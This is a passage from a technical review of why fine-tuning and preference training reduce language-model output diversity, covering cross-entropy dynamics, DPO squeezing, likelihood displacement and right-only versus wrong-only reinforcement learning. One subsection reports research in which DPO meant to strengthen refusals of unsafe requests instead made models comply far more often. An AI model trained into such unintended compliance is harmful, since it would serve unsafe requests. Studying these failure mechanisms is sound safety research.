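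One commenter objected to measuring mode collapse by the entropy of single tokens, which can miss the sameness of answers that differ only in wording, like the lighthouse stories. In the commenter's experience, text-davinci-003 wrote much less varied poetry than text-davinci-002. The commenter also cited an anecdote retold in *Mysteries of mode collapse*, about a GPT model that OpenAI had trained too hard for positive sentiment. Its stories ended in a wedding party whatever the prompt. The commenter proposed comparing whole answers by their embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent meaning. One of the researchers had tried this, but the embeddings placed similar answers far apart.

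### How matching the data can leave one answer

On average, a cross-entropy step moves the model's probabilities towards the frequencies in the data, so training on varied data should preserve variety. But a fine-tuning dataset often has only one answer to each prompt. Even if many continuations would be good, one token then has a frequency of 1 and every other token has a frequency of 0.

Suppose A and B are equally good in the four-token example, but the only example answer uses B. The table shows the approximate effect of repeated updates on B with η = 0.1.

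| Updates on B | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.300 | 0.150 | 0.050 |
| 80 | 0.053 | 0.900 | 0.032 | 0.015 |
| 750 | 0.0044 | 0.990 | 0.0035 | 0.0021 |
| 7,500 | 0.0004 | 0.999 | 0.0003 | 0.0003 |

The probability of A falls by nearly nine-tenths in the first 80 updates, although nothing in the data marks A as wrong. Later updates lower it by less but never raise it, so repeated passes through the dataset (epochs) keep making alternatives less likely.

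This confidence can extend to prompts outside the training set. Dang and colleagues illustrate this with a linear classifier that has enough parameters to separate its training examples perfectly. Training can then always reduce the cross-entropy loss by making the weights larger, which pushes predictions towards 0 or 1. On new examples, the classifier became more accurate on average, but its wrong predictions also became more confident.

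Filtering a model's own samples makes cross-entropy resemble reinforcement learning. Suppose the model draws token c with probability p_c and raters accept it with probability a_c. If ā is the overall acceptance rate, the accepted data contain c with frequency p_c a_c / ā, so the first average step changes c's logit by

ηp_c(a_c − ā) / ā

This is the average REINFORCE step with acceptance as the reward, divided by ā. Among equally good tokens, the more common one therefore gets the larger increase at first. But the dataset stays fixed, so the probabilities stop changing once the model matches it. If raters always accept A and B and always reject C and D, training ends with A at 0.625 and B at 0.375, the same ratio as before training.

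How developers collect the samples can narrow the data further. Sampling at a temperature of 0.7 would raise the ratio of A to B from 1.67 to 2.07. Keeping only one accepted sample per prompt would again leave a single target token.

### Narrow and broad fine-tuning data

Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, separate the effect of limited data from the effect of the training rule. They compare the model's collision probability S with that of the target distribution from which the data come. If q_c is token c's target probability and d_c is the model's average error on it over independent training runs, the average difference in S is

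V + Σ_c d_c² + 2 Σ_c q_c d_c

where V is the total variance of the token probabilities across runs. The first two terms cannot be negative, so they push towards collapse, but the third can have either sign.

Suppose the target gives A and B probability 0.5 each, and every run memorises a single example. Half the runs end with A and half with B, so the average error is zero, but each run has S = 1 instead of 0.5. The variance accounts for the entire difference. A model that gives four tokens 0.25 each before training has S = 0.25, so it is more varied than the target. The third term is then −0.5, which outweighs the squared errors, which sum to 0.25.

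Skobelev and colleagues also prove that the difference in S is at most the square root of the KL divergence from the target to the model, so a divergence of 0.01 limits the difference to 0.1. So a model that closely matches the full target cannot be badly collapsed, although a model can match a small sample from that target and still collapse.

To test this, they fine-tuned four instruction-following models on answers from three large public surveys and measured the average similarity between two answers to the same question. Before fine-tuning, three models had median similarity 1.6 to 2.9 times that of the human answers. With enough data, all four came close to the human level. On human solutions to programming problems, the models started at 0.74 to 1.64 times the human level, and those above and below it both moved towards it. These datasets have many people's answers to the same question,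 which ordinary instruction data often lack. The survey runs also stopped early, which limits memorisation.

*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* followed the Olmo 3 models, whose developers published the training data and a copy of the model from each training stage. The Think series was first fine-tuned on about 2.3 million reasoning examples generated by two other models. The Instruct series started from the fine-tuned Think model and used more varied sources. Both series then went through direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, and finally reinforcement learning. The RL-Zero series had only reinforcement learning.

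The table gives changes in diversity of meaning, as a percentage of the base model's diversity, averaged over 15 tasks.

| Series | After supervised fine-tuning | Change from DPO | Change from reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | – | – | −7 | 93% |

Instruct's fine-tuning started from the fine-tuned Think model and recovered a median of 40% of the lost diversity, so cross-entropy training on broader data made a collapsed model more varied. Reinforcement learning sometimes reduced diversity. On the mathematics benchmark GSM8K, it lowered Instruct's diversity by an amount equal to 37% of the base model's.

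The results also support the commenter's objection about token entropy. On creative-writing prompts, the Think model's score for variety of wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while its score for variety of meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. Judges preferred its stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time, so the fine-tuning also improved the writing. RL-Zero kept nearly all its variety in this task, but its stories were no better than the base model's, and it was not rewarded for creative writing.

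Some of the lost diversity consisted of wrong answers. When the comparison included only correct answers, 38% of the loss remained on a programming benchmark and 83% on an instruction-following benchmark.

### Falling pass@k and averaged weights

Dang and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma-2-2B and Qwen-2.5-0.5B for ten epochs on 30,000 rephrased mathematics problems with solutions. Pass@1 kept improving, but pass@4 and pass@32 peaked early. The researchers sampled 100 solutions from Gemma for each GSM8K test problem and found that the solutions became less varied in their final answers, sequences of arithmetic operations and meaning, because the model was converging on one line of reasoning per problem.

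For a single problem, pass@k rises whenever the chance of a right answer rises. A fall in average pass@k therefore means that training made right answers less likely on some problems, even as average accuracy improved. For k = 2 the relation is exact:

average pass@2 = 1 − (average error)² − variance of the error across problems

Longer fine-tuning lowered Gemma's average error, but its accuracy on individual problems gathered near 0 and 1, and the growing variance reduced pass@k.

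The remedy was to average the parameters of two versions of the model, a late one and the one after the first epoch. The averaged model had better pass@1 than the late version and better pass@k than the early one. Raising the late version's temperature also increased variety, but made individual answers less accurate. Reinforcement learning starting from the averaged model reached higher pass@1 with less data than when starting from either version alone.

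Dang and colleagues found a milder effect in a larger test. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for five epochs on 114,000 general reasoning examples and tested it on competition mathematics. Pass@k improved more slowly than pass@1 but did not fall.

### Losses that leave room for alternatives

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) change the loss itself in *Preserving Diversity in Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*. They describe a cross-entropy step as moving logit from the unsampled tokens to the target. They object that this lowers the logits of plausible alternatives, such as "tea" when the text has "coffee", and that training continues to do so until the alternatives have almost no probability.

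Their example has probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, with the third token as the target. The threshold is S − 0.2 = 0.1, so to first order the fourth token's probability does not change, although its logit falls. This makes the first objection weaker than the second.

Their method, GEM, replaces the step η(e_u − p) with η(e_u − g), where g is a modified version of the model's distribution:

g_c ∝ p_c^(1/β)

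With β = 1 this is cross-entropy. With smaller β, g puts more weight on likely tokens, so the update mainly lowers their logits. At β = 0 it lowers only the dominant token's logit, and the updates stop once the target becomes the dominant token. In the example, the second and fourth tokens then gain probability along with the target, and only the first loses probability.

For β above 0, the average step is zero when g matches the data frequencies q, which happens when p_c is proportional to q_c^β. If one answer makes up 99% of the data and another makes up 1%, β = 0.5 would give the second a probability of about 9%. GEM thus produces a flatter distribution instead of matching the data exactly. If the data contain only one answer, a positive β slows the collapse but does not stop it.

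Li and colleagues tested GEM on models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. With Llama-3.1-8B and repeated sampling, GEM beat cross-entropy by 5 points on chat and 8 points on programming. It often matched the baselines with half as many samples, and it reduced the loss of earlier abilities by 83%.

Klypa and Cherednichenko (2026), in *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning*, also found that several models produced a narrower range of outputs after fine-tuning. They attribute this to the neglect of rare patterns in the data and the forgetting of existing knowledge, and propose a loss called TOFU to counter both. Chen, Liu and Meng (2026), in *SED-SFT*, instead add an entropy bonus at selected positions. After reinforcement learning, their models averaged 2.06 and 1.20 points higher across eight mathematics benchmarks than models first fine-tuned with cross-entropy.

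A different group of losses changes the weight on each token. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradients Must Earn Their Influence*, show that any loss f(p_u) gives the cross-entropy logit step multiplied by a weight of −f′(p_u)p_u. This weight is 1 for cross-entropy and p_u for the loss 1 − p_u. Weighting by p_u, as DFT also does, protects the model's existing distribution from surprising or incorrect data but also slows the learning of rare answers.

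Wang and colleagues' loss, DEFT, adjusts the weight according to how concentrated the distribution is, as measured by −log S. It behaves like cross-entropy when the model is uncertain and like 1 − p_u when the model is confident. They designed it to improve accuracy, and they consider it a fault that cross-entropy sharpens confident predictions only weakly.

### Cross-entropy as a policy gradient with reward 1/p

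Wu and colleagues also found benefits from sharper distributions. Their method builds on the on-policy form of cross-entropy, in which the reward is 1/p_u for the data token and 0 for any other. They derive this form from the identity that the gradient of log p_u equals the gradient of p_u divided by p_u:

∇log p_u = Σ_a p_a × r_a × ∇log p_a

Here r_a is the reward for token a, which we treat as a constant when taking the gradient. The probability p_u of drawing the data token cancels the 1/p_u in that token's reward.

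Changing the reward in this form of cross-entropy gives other training rules. Wu and colleagues raise 1/p_u to the power (1 − p_u)^β, where β is unrelated to GEM's β. With β = 0 the rule is ordinary cross-entropy. For a data token with probability 0.5, β = −0.25 raises the reward from 2 to 2.28, and β = 0.5 lowers it to 1.63. The corresponding weights on the logit step are 1.14 and 0.82. Setting β to −0.25 makes the model more peaked, while 0.5 leaves it flatter. Wu and colleagues also tried small rewards for wrong tokens among the model's top 100 and small penalties for wrong tokens outside the top 100.

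They pretrained models on 500 billion tokens, continued with another 100 billion that included more reasoning text, and then used reinforcement learning on mathematics. At both 4 billion and 10 billion parameters, the more peaked version (β = −0.25) did better in reinforcement learning than the flatter one.

This seems to conflict with the gains Dang and colleagues and Chen and colleagues obtained by preserving diversity before reinforcement learning. But Wu and colleagues changed token entropy during pretraining on huge and varied text, whereas the other two groups worked on fine-tuning with far less data. A more peaked next-token distribution can remove unsuitable tokens without removing whole solution methods, so high token entropy is not a reliable sign that a model will explore useful alternatives.

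### When one answer dominates the data

*Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) analyses fine-tuning on data that contain several correct answers in very unequal amounts. In its theoretical model, each question has K correct answers, one common in the data and the rest rare. A small attention network takes one large training step, either to reduce cross-entropy on these data or to increase the total probability of all correct answers, as in reinforcement learning.

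Both versions learn to answer the training questions correctly. Reinforcement learning gives each correct answer a probability close to 1/K, while supervised fine-tuning favours the one most common in its data. On new prompts for which only one of the K answers is right, the reinforcement-learned model nearly always succeeds. The fine-tuned model also nearly always succeeds if that answer made up at least 1/log K of the data, but has at most a 50% chance if its share was 1/K or less. At most log K answers can have a share of 1/log K or more, so when K is 100, at most four can.

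The equal treatment of correct answers depends on the theoretical model starting with all its attention parameters at zero, which makes the K answers almost equally likely before training. The model is also trained on the exact average reward instead of samples. On average, REINFORCE updates keep equally likely correct answers equal but widen any existing gap between them, so the theorem does not imply that reinforcement learning would even out the probabilities in a model that already prefers one answer.

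Hou and colleagues also compared the two kinds of training on Qwen2.5-7B, using the same mathematics problems. Reinforcement learning raised the model's average score on general reasoning tasks from 33.8 to 43.8. Supervised fine-tuning with one correct solution per problem did about as well on mathematics but worse on the general reasoning tasks. However, reinforcement learning had used eight sampled solutions per problem. Most of the gap disappeared when the fine-tuning data had as many correct solutions as were sampled during reinforcement learning, about 39,000. Adding about 98,000 incorrect solutions closed the rest of the gap, perhaps because many of them contained correct intermediate steps.

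Hou and colleagues had another model label the method in each solution to see what the larger datasets added. The labels covered 138 methods, most of them rare. Datasets with more solutions per problem included more of the rare methods. Models trained on these datasets used the rare methods more often on the general reasoning tasks and solved more questions with them.

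## Rejected answers in direct preference optimisation: where the probability goes

Supervised fine-tuning uses only positive weights, so it never directly penalises an answer, whereas direct preference optimisation (DPO) does. DPO trains on pairs of answers to the same prompt and raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. These answers often come from a fixed dataset written by other models or people, so DPO can combine negative weights, as in policy-gradient training, with off-policy tokens, as in cross-entropy training.

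### The loss and its gradient

DPO starts from the target of KL-regularised reinforcement learning, π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β). The reference model π_ref is usually the fine-tuned model before DPO. Solving for the reward gives

r(y) = β log(π(y) / π_ref(y)) + constant

where the constant is the same for every answer to a prompt. In the Bradley–Terry model of human choice, people prefer answer y⁺ to answer y⁻ with probability σ(r(y⁺) − r(y⁻)), where σ(m) = 1 / (1 + exp(−m)). The constants cancel, and the loss for one pair is

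L = −log σ(m)

m = β [log(π(y⁺) / π_ref(y⁺)) − log(π(y⁻) / π_ref(y⁻))]

Training therefore needs no separate reward model and no samples from the model being trained. The margin m measures how much more strongly the model favours the preferred answer over the rejected one than the reference model does.

Ren and Sutherland (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, derive the gradient in terms of logits. It consists of two cross-entropy gradients with opposite signs. At each position in the preferred answer, the logit step is ηw(e_u − p) with w = β(1 − σ(m)). At each position in the rejected answer, the step has the same form, with −w in place of w.

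Training starts with m = 0, so if β is 0.1, the weights are initially 0.05 and −0.05. They shrink slowly as the margin grows, halving only when m reaches log 3. By then, the ratio of the preferred answer's probability to the rejected answer's has grown about 59,000-fold.

### Both answers can become less likely

The loss depends only on the difference between two log-probabilities, so it can fall while both answers lose probability. *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) gives an extreme example, with GPT-2 Medium trained on 100 pairs for 1,000 epochs. The average log-probability of the preferred answers fell from −247 to −308, which divides a typical answer's probability by more than 10²⁶. The average for the rejected answers fell further, from −259 to −437, so the loss still decreased.

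*MaPPO* (2025) recounts an earlier argument by Rafailov and colleagues, which explains why answers drawn from the reference model lose log-probability on average, but not why preferred and rejected answers both do. For answers drawn from the reference model, the average of log(π/π_ref) equals −KL(π_ref ‖ π), which is negative once the model changes. This average includes the rejected answers, so if their log-probability falls far enough, that of the preferred answers can rise.

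### What the squeezing effect guarantees

Ren and Sutherland's explanation concerns the negative half of the update. They analyse a classifier with a softmax output and fixed input features, where a step on one label changes the logits by the same formula as before, with the step size multiplied by the squared length of the feature vector. They prove two results about a negative step on label u:

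- The probability of u falls.
- The most probable label other than u gains probability.

Both results hold for a step of any size. Let κ = η|w|. Before rescaling the probabilities to sum to 1, the step multiplies the probability p_c of each unsampled label c by exp(κp_c) and multiplies p_u by exp(−κ(1 − p_u)). Rescaling then divides every probability by the average multiplier. The most probable label other than u has the largest multiplier, so its probability rises. Only u has a multiplier below 1, so p_u falls.

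Ren and Sutherland describe the changes to the remaining labels as trends, because the changes depend on the distribution. Likely labels tend to gain probability and unlikely ones to lose it. This squeeze is stronger when the distribution is more peaked or the rejected label is less likely. These trends follow from the threshold S − p_u, which an unsampled token's probability must exceed for the token to gain from a penalty. Every other label gains equally if the distribution is uniform, but the top label may be the only one to gain if it is very peaked.

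In the four-token example, a penalty on D raises the probability of A and lowers the probabilities of B and C. The table shows approximately what happens if training repeats this penalty with η = 0.1 and w = −1.

| Penalties on D | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.300 | 0.150 | 0.050 |
| 10 | 0.592 | 0.277 | 0.118 | 0.013 |
| 50 | 0.955 | 0.035 | 0.010 | 0.00002 |

D's probability could fall by at most 0.05, so nearly nine-tenths of A's gain came from B and C. If B was as good as A, this is mode collapse, even though no update penalised B.

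### Why it matters who wrote the rejected answer

Ren and Sutherland use a 50-label classifier with several likely labels to illustrate how the effect of penalising a rejected label depends on its probability. When they penalised the most likely label, its probability went mainly to the other likely labels. When they penalised a label with a probability of about 0.00001, the top label became more likely and all the others became less likely, including those that had been fairly likely.

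An answer from another model or a person often contains tokens that the trained model finds unlikely, so penalising it resembles the second case. An answer sampled from the trained model consists mostly of likely tokens. If each rejected answer comes from the current model, e_u − p averages to zero at every position. The negative step also averages to zero if its weight doesn't depend on which answer the model drew, leaving on average only the cross-entropy step on the preferred answer. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) tested a similar prediction on two datasets and found that DPO with on-policy rejected answers performed almost identically to continued fine-tuning on the preferred answers alone.

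Answers that start out on-policy don't stay on-policy if the dataset is fixed. REINFORCE samples a penalised token less and less often, whereas DPO trains on the same rejected answer every epoch, however unlikely it has become. Only the shrinking weight on DPO's gradient limits the penalty, and that weight depends on the margin between the chosen and rejected answers, not on the rejected answer's probability alone.

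Outside DPO, negative examples can do more damage as data become more off-policy. When *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on grade-school mathematics, accuracy under plain REINFORCE dropped substantially as the data became more off-policy. DPO degraded less, perhaps because the weight it gives a pair shrinks once the pair is well separated, but it still did much worse than the paper's proposed method.

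### Tracking the missing probability

Ren and Sutherland trained Pythia models with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters and Qwen1.5 models with 0.5 and 1.8 billion. They used 5,000 pairs from each of two preference datasets, Anthropic-HH and UltraFeedback. For 500 of the prompts, they tracked the log-probabilities of many possible responses during training:

- the preferred and rejected answers
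- ChatGPT's rephrasings of both
- preferred answers to other questions
- unrelated English sentences
- random sequences of words

During supervised fine-tuning, the preferred answers kept gaining probability, while rephrasings and other ordinary English gained a little at first and then declined. During DPO, all these kinds of response eventually lost probability, though the preferred answers sometimes rose at first. The preferred answers fell more slowly than their rephrasings, and the rejected answers fell faster than theirs, which fits DPO pushing preferred answers up and rejected answers down. But these two pushes don't explain why unrelated sentences also fell.

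To find where the probability had gone, Ren and Sutherland measured the log-probability of the model's most likely next token at each position in the preferred answer. The sum over all positions rose from −113 to −63 in eight epochs of DPO. Fine-tuning had raised the log-probability of the preferred answers from about −130 to −90. Ren and Sutherland suggest that this sharpening during DPO may explain why models sometimes repeat phrases afterwards.

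The measurement shows that predictions became more concentrated, but not directly that the penalties caused this. The penalties apply at positions in the rejected answer, and can affect predictions along the preferred answer only through parameters that all positions share. A second observation supports the explanation. Ren and Sutherland fine-tuned models for 0, 1 or 10 epochs before DPO, and the probabilities of the tracked responses fell faster during DPO after longer fine-tuning. Longer fine-tuning on preferred answers makes predictions more peaked and rejected answers less likely, which are the two conditions that strengthen the squeeze.

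### Fine-tuning on the rejected answers first

If penalties damage the distribution most when they fall on unlikely answers, making rejected answers more likely beforehand should help. Ren and Sutherland therefore fine-tuned a model on both the preferred and the rejected answers before running DPO as usual. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) describes this as making the rejected answers more on-policy.

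They tested this on Qwen1.5-1.8B with two epochs of fine-tuning. The top choices lost probability at the start of DPO because many of them now belonged to rejected answers. They also ended lower than under the standard procedure. The other tracked responses lost probability more slowly. GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku compared the two procedures' answers to about 1,000 test questions. The table gives the percentage of comparisons won by the model fine-tuned on both kinds of answer.

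| Epochs of DPO | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Claude 3 Haiku |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47.3% | 46.8% |
| 2 | 65.2% | 51.5% |
| 4 | 69.3% | 60.5% |
| 6 | 66.7% | 54.3% |

Before DPO, the extra data made the model slightly worse, as expected from training on rejected answers. After DPO, the extra data made the model better, although the judges disagreed about how much. The comparisons left out degenerate answers, such as ones that repeated a phrase, so they don't measure the most visible symptom of a squeeze.

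### Likelihood displacement

In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) use the term "likelihood displacement" for cases where the preferred answers' average log-probability falls while the loss improves. They call it benign if the probability goes to answers that are just as good, and catastrophic if it goes to much worse ones.

They object that the squeezing effect, as Ren and Sutherland model it, cannot make the preferred answer fall. Suppose both answers are single tokens. Both steps then act on the same distribution, and adding them gives

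ηw(e₊ − p) − ηw(e₋ − p) = ηw(e₊ − e₋)

where e₊ and e₋ mark the preferred and rejected tokens. The two −p terms cancel. Only the preferred token's logit rises, so its probability must rise too, and all the tokens outside the pair keep their ratios.

Suppose B is preferred and D is rejected in the four-token example, with η = 0.1 and weights of +1 on B and −1 on D. To first order, B's probability rises by 0.0225, while A's falls by 0.0125, C's by 0.0038 and D's by 0.0063. The penalty on D alone would have raised A's probability.

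Ren and Sutherland accept that the two pushes cancel in identical contexts, but argue that the squeeze dominates when the contexts are dissimilar. Longer answers do have different contexts after the first token where they differ. This argument doesn't cover single-token answers, which Razin and colleagues tested directly. They prompted the model to say whether it agreed with a statement. After one epoch of fine-tuning on the preferred tokens, they trained with DPO on a single prompt, using a different prompt in each of ten runs. The table gives the largest fall in the preferred token's probability during training, averaged over the ten runs.

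| Model | Preferred | Rejected | Probability of the preferred token | Tokens that gained include |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | No | Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | Yes |
| Gemma-2B | No | Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | yes, Yeah |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes | No | 0.99 → 0.03 | yes |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure | Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | Maybe, No, Never |

Training a model to prefer "No" to "Never" could thus make it answer "Yes". In most of these runs, the preferred token was also the dominant token, so the squeezing effect would have raised its probability. Its probability fell instead, so this is neither the squeezing effect nor mode collapse in the usual sense.

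### Similar answers inside the network

The explanation of Razin and colleagues depends on how a language model computes its logits. The network turns the context into a list of numbers h, the hidden embedding. Each token c has a list of its own, W_c, called its unembedding, and its logit is the inner product W_c · h. Training changes h as well as the unembeddings. For single-token answers, the DPO step moves h in the direction W₊ − W₋, which changes the logit of every token c in proportion to

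W_c · (W₊ − W₋)

A made-up example with two-dimensional unembeddings shows how the preferred token can lose probability. Let the preferred token "No" be (1, 0), the rejected token "Never" be (1.5, 0.5), and "Yes" be (−1, 0). Moving h in the direction from "Never" to "No", (−0.5, −0.5), changes the logits of "No", "Never" and "Yes" in proportion to −0.5, −1 and +0.5. "No" gains on "Never", as DPO requires, but "Yes" gains on both. The changes to the unembeddings still favour "No", so it loses probability only if the movement of h outweighs them. That is more likely when the preferred and rejected tokens have similar unembeddings, because most of what they share cancels out of W₊ − W₋.

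For longer answers, the hidden embeddings at all positions matter too. Razin and colleagues derive a measure of similarity, the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score:

CHES = H⁺ · H⁻ − H⁺ · H⁺

H⁺ is the sum of the hidden embeddings along the preferred answer, and H⁻ is the same sum for the rejected one. Their theory predicts that pairs with higher scores cause more displacement. To test this, they trained models on 512-pair groups with different scores. On UltraFeedback, ranking the groups by score gave exactly the same order as ranking them by how far the probability of the preferred answers fell. In the lowest-scoring groups, the preferred answers gained probability. Similarity of wording, measured by edit distance, did not predict displacement.

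### When training to refuse makes a model comply

Razin and colleagues then trained Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests from the SORRY-Bench benchmark. Each model wrote two answers to every prompt. A refusal counted as better than a non-refusal, and a reward model ranked two answers of the same kind. For more than 70% of the prompts, both answers were refusals, so training penalised one refusal in favour of another.

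DPO lowered the share of training prompts that Llama refused from 74.4% to 33.4%, and the share that Gemma refused from 80.5% to 54.8%. Refusals fell similarly on test prompts. The training was meant only to increase refusals, so a trade-off with helpfulness cannot explain the drop.

The results also go against the idea that off-policy data alone explains the drop in refusals. The preference pairs that caused the drop came from the models themselves, whereas DPO on human-labelled answers from a varied set of other models raised the probability of the preferred answers and did not reduce refusals. Keeping only the 5% of the models' own pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores also prevented the drop, as did adding a cross-entropy term for the preferred answer, but filtering raised refusals more.

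The two explanations therefore imply different changes to the data. Ren and Sutherland's suggests making unlikely rejected answers more likely before DPO, while Razin and colleagues' suggests removing pairs whose answers the network represents similarly. Both mechanisms could operate in the same run. Razin and colleagues do not expect displacement to be harmful in every setting, since DPO has often improved models' ability to follow general instructions.

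### Later tests of the two explanations

Mouiche and Bahi (2026), in *Gradient-Gated DPO*, tested the squeezing explanation by weakening penalties on rejected answers that were already unlikely. Their method multiplies the rejected answer's term in the loss by

g = σ(50(s − 0.10))

where s is the geometric mean of the rejected answer's token probabilities. At s = 0.2 the term keeps 99% of its strength, and at s = 0.05 it keeps about 8%.

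They compared this gate with IPO, which trains towards a fixed margin, and Cal-DPO, which pulls the implied rewards towards fixed targets. The table gives changes in average log-probability for Pythia-410M on Anthropic-HH.

| Method | Preferred answers | Unrelated answers | Growth in margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | −11.9 | −27.6 | 14.5 |
| DPO after fine-tuning on both answers | −12.2 | −20.3 | 8.9 |
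| IPO | −1.0 | −7.8 | 8.5 |
| Cal-DPO | +1.0 | −3.0 | 7.8 |
| DPO with the gate | +1.2 | −1.4 | 8.5 |

Under ordinary DPO, the model's top choices gained 5.9 while everything else fell, as the squeezing explanation predicts. The gate reversed the fall in preferred answers, which rose in all eight combinations of four models and two datasets. But IPO and Cal-DPO also stopped most or all of the fall without checking how likely the rejected answer was, so limiting the separation between the two answers may be enough. Ren and Sutherland's remedy, fine-tuning on both answers before DPO, gave unrelated answers some protection in this setting but did not protect the preferred ones.

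The size of the drop also varied between models. With ordinary DPO on Anthropic-HH, the preferred answers fell by 6.2 for Qwen1.5-7B but by only 0.06 for LLaMA-7B. On UltraFeedback, they rose by 1.1 for LLaMA-7B. Mouiche and Bahi tested only two models of this size, so the difference could come from the models' earlier training or from how likely the rejected answers were under each model.

Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization*, reproduced the squeeze with three labels. They trained a classifier on one label, then penalised a second. Only the first label gained probability, while the second and third lost it. Their remedy shifts the output layer's parameters slightly before computing each gradient, which counteracts the fastest-growing part of the penalty's effect. In GPT-2 and Pythia-2.8B, a version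 of this method raised the probability of the preferred answers and stopped the most confident responses from gaining probability.

Interactions between pairs may also contribute to displacement. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) found that a step on one pair raised the probability of the preferred answer and of answers similar in meaning, lowered that of the rejected answer, and hardly changed that of unrelated answers. In training on many pairs, steps on one pair affected related answers in others, which the paper suggests can lower the probability of preferred answers. The single-prompt experiments of Razin and colleagues show that displacement can occur without these interactions, but under their theory other pairs can also make it worse.

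*A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) builds on the similarity explanation. Its method uses ambiguous pairs only to evaluate small random changes to the model, favouring those that make the preferred answer more likely and the rejected one less likely. The DPO loss, by contrast, does not require the preferred answer to become more likely.

Off-policy rejected answers can still be useful. To train the Olmo 3 Think model, the developers paired preferred answers from Qwen3-32B with rejected answers from the much weaker Qwen3-0.6B. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that DPO on these pairs substantially improved the model's mathematics and programming, whereas further fine-tuning on the preferred answers alone made the model worse. In the diversity measurements described earlier, DPO also reduced the variety of the Think model's answers far less than the fine-tuning before it did.

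## Training on only right or only wrong answers in mathematics

Reinforcement learning on mathematics problems penalises answers that the model has just written, whereas the rejected answers in DPO often come from other sources. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) studied these penalties separately from rewards by training models on only their right answers or only their wrong ones.

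### Two halves of the training signal

Zhu and colleagues trained the model on the 7,500 training problems in MATH, a collection of competition mathematics. The model wrote eight answers to each problem, and a program gave right answers a reward of +1 and wrong ones −1. Right-only training discarded the wrong answers, and wrong-only training discarded the right ones. Neither method subtracted the average reward, because the remaining answers all had the same reward and subtracting it would have made every advantage zero. For comparison, Zhu and colleagues also trained with PPO and GRPO, which use both right and wrong answers.

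The table gives results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, in percent. Its last row is a weighted combination of the two halves, described below.

| Training | MATH pass@1 | MATH pass@256 | AIME 2025 pass@1 | AIME 2025 pass@256 | AMC 2023 pass@1 | AMC 2023 pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 | 41.0 | 100.0 |
| Right answers only | 74.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 | 62.6 | 92.5 |
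| Wrong answers only | 75.7 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 | 60.9 | 100.0 |
| PPO | 76.6 | 96.3 | 8.5 | 43.3 | 62.0 | 97.5 |
| GRPO | 76.3 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 50.0 | 61.7 | 97.5 |
| Weighted-REINFORCE | 76.6 | 96.7 | 10.6 | 56.7 | 62.0 | 97.5 |

Wrong-only training achieved nearly all of GRPO's gain in pass@1 without reinforcing right answers, and it kept the original model's pass@256 on MATH. Right-only training also improved pass@1, but on MATH it fell behind the original model once the models had four attempts at each problem. The differences on AIME at 256 attempts are less reliable because the competition has only 30 problems, so the gap between 46.7% and 53.3% is two problems.

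The model's entropy on test problems dropped quickly under right-only training and stayed close to its original level under wrong-only training. Entropy under PPO and GRPO was between the two. PPO and GRPO also used a small KL penalty, while right-only and wrong-only training did not, so the methods differed in more than the answers they trained on.

The contrast was sharper with Qwen3-4B, which has a "thinking" mode in which it reasons at length and scores 94.5% on MATH. Zhu and colleagues trained and tested it with that mode off. Wrong-only training raised pass@1 to 94.0% and GRPO raised it to 93.9%, so both recovered almost all of the thinking mode's accuracy. Right-only training did not improve the model, and lowered its pass@k on MATH and AMC. Zhu and colleagues conclude that right-only training reinforces the model's already dominant behaviour, even when a better one is available.

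### The same average update with different noise

Training on only right answers is REINFORCE with a reward of 1 for right answers and 0 for wrong ones, while training on only wrong answers uses rewards of 0 and −1. These rewards differ by a constant, and subtracting a constant from every reward doesn't change the average update. So if the answers are sampled from the current model and weighted equally in the step, the two methods change the logits identically on average.

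The individual updates are very different, however. Suppose A and B are right in the four-token example, C and D are wrong, and η = 0.1. Right-only training updates the model on four draws in five. Drawing A raises the log of the ratio of A's probability to B's by 0.08, and drawing B lowers it by 0.12. Wrong-only training updates the model on one draw in five, raising the log-ratio by 0.02 each time. The log-ratio rises by an average of 0.004 per draw in both cases, but the standard deviation is 0.087 for right-only training and 0.008 for wrong-only training. The log-ratio between two equally good answers therefore fluctuates about eleven times as much under right-only training.

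As the model improves, the gap widens between the number of sampled answers that right-only and wrong-only training use for updates. At 99% accuracy, right-only training updates the model on 99 of every 100 sampled answers and wrong-only training on one. This gap could explain much of the difference in pass@256.

Zhu and colleagues' runs did not exactly meet the conditions for identical averages. They clipped large changes and split each batch of sampled answers into four successive updates, so the later updates used answers from a slightly older model. The comparison still resembles the experiments of Chung and colleagues, in which low baselines also made the policy concentrate its probability on fewer choices sooner.

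### The gradient analysis and its extra factor

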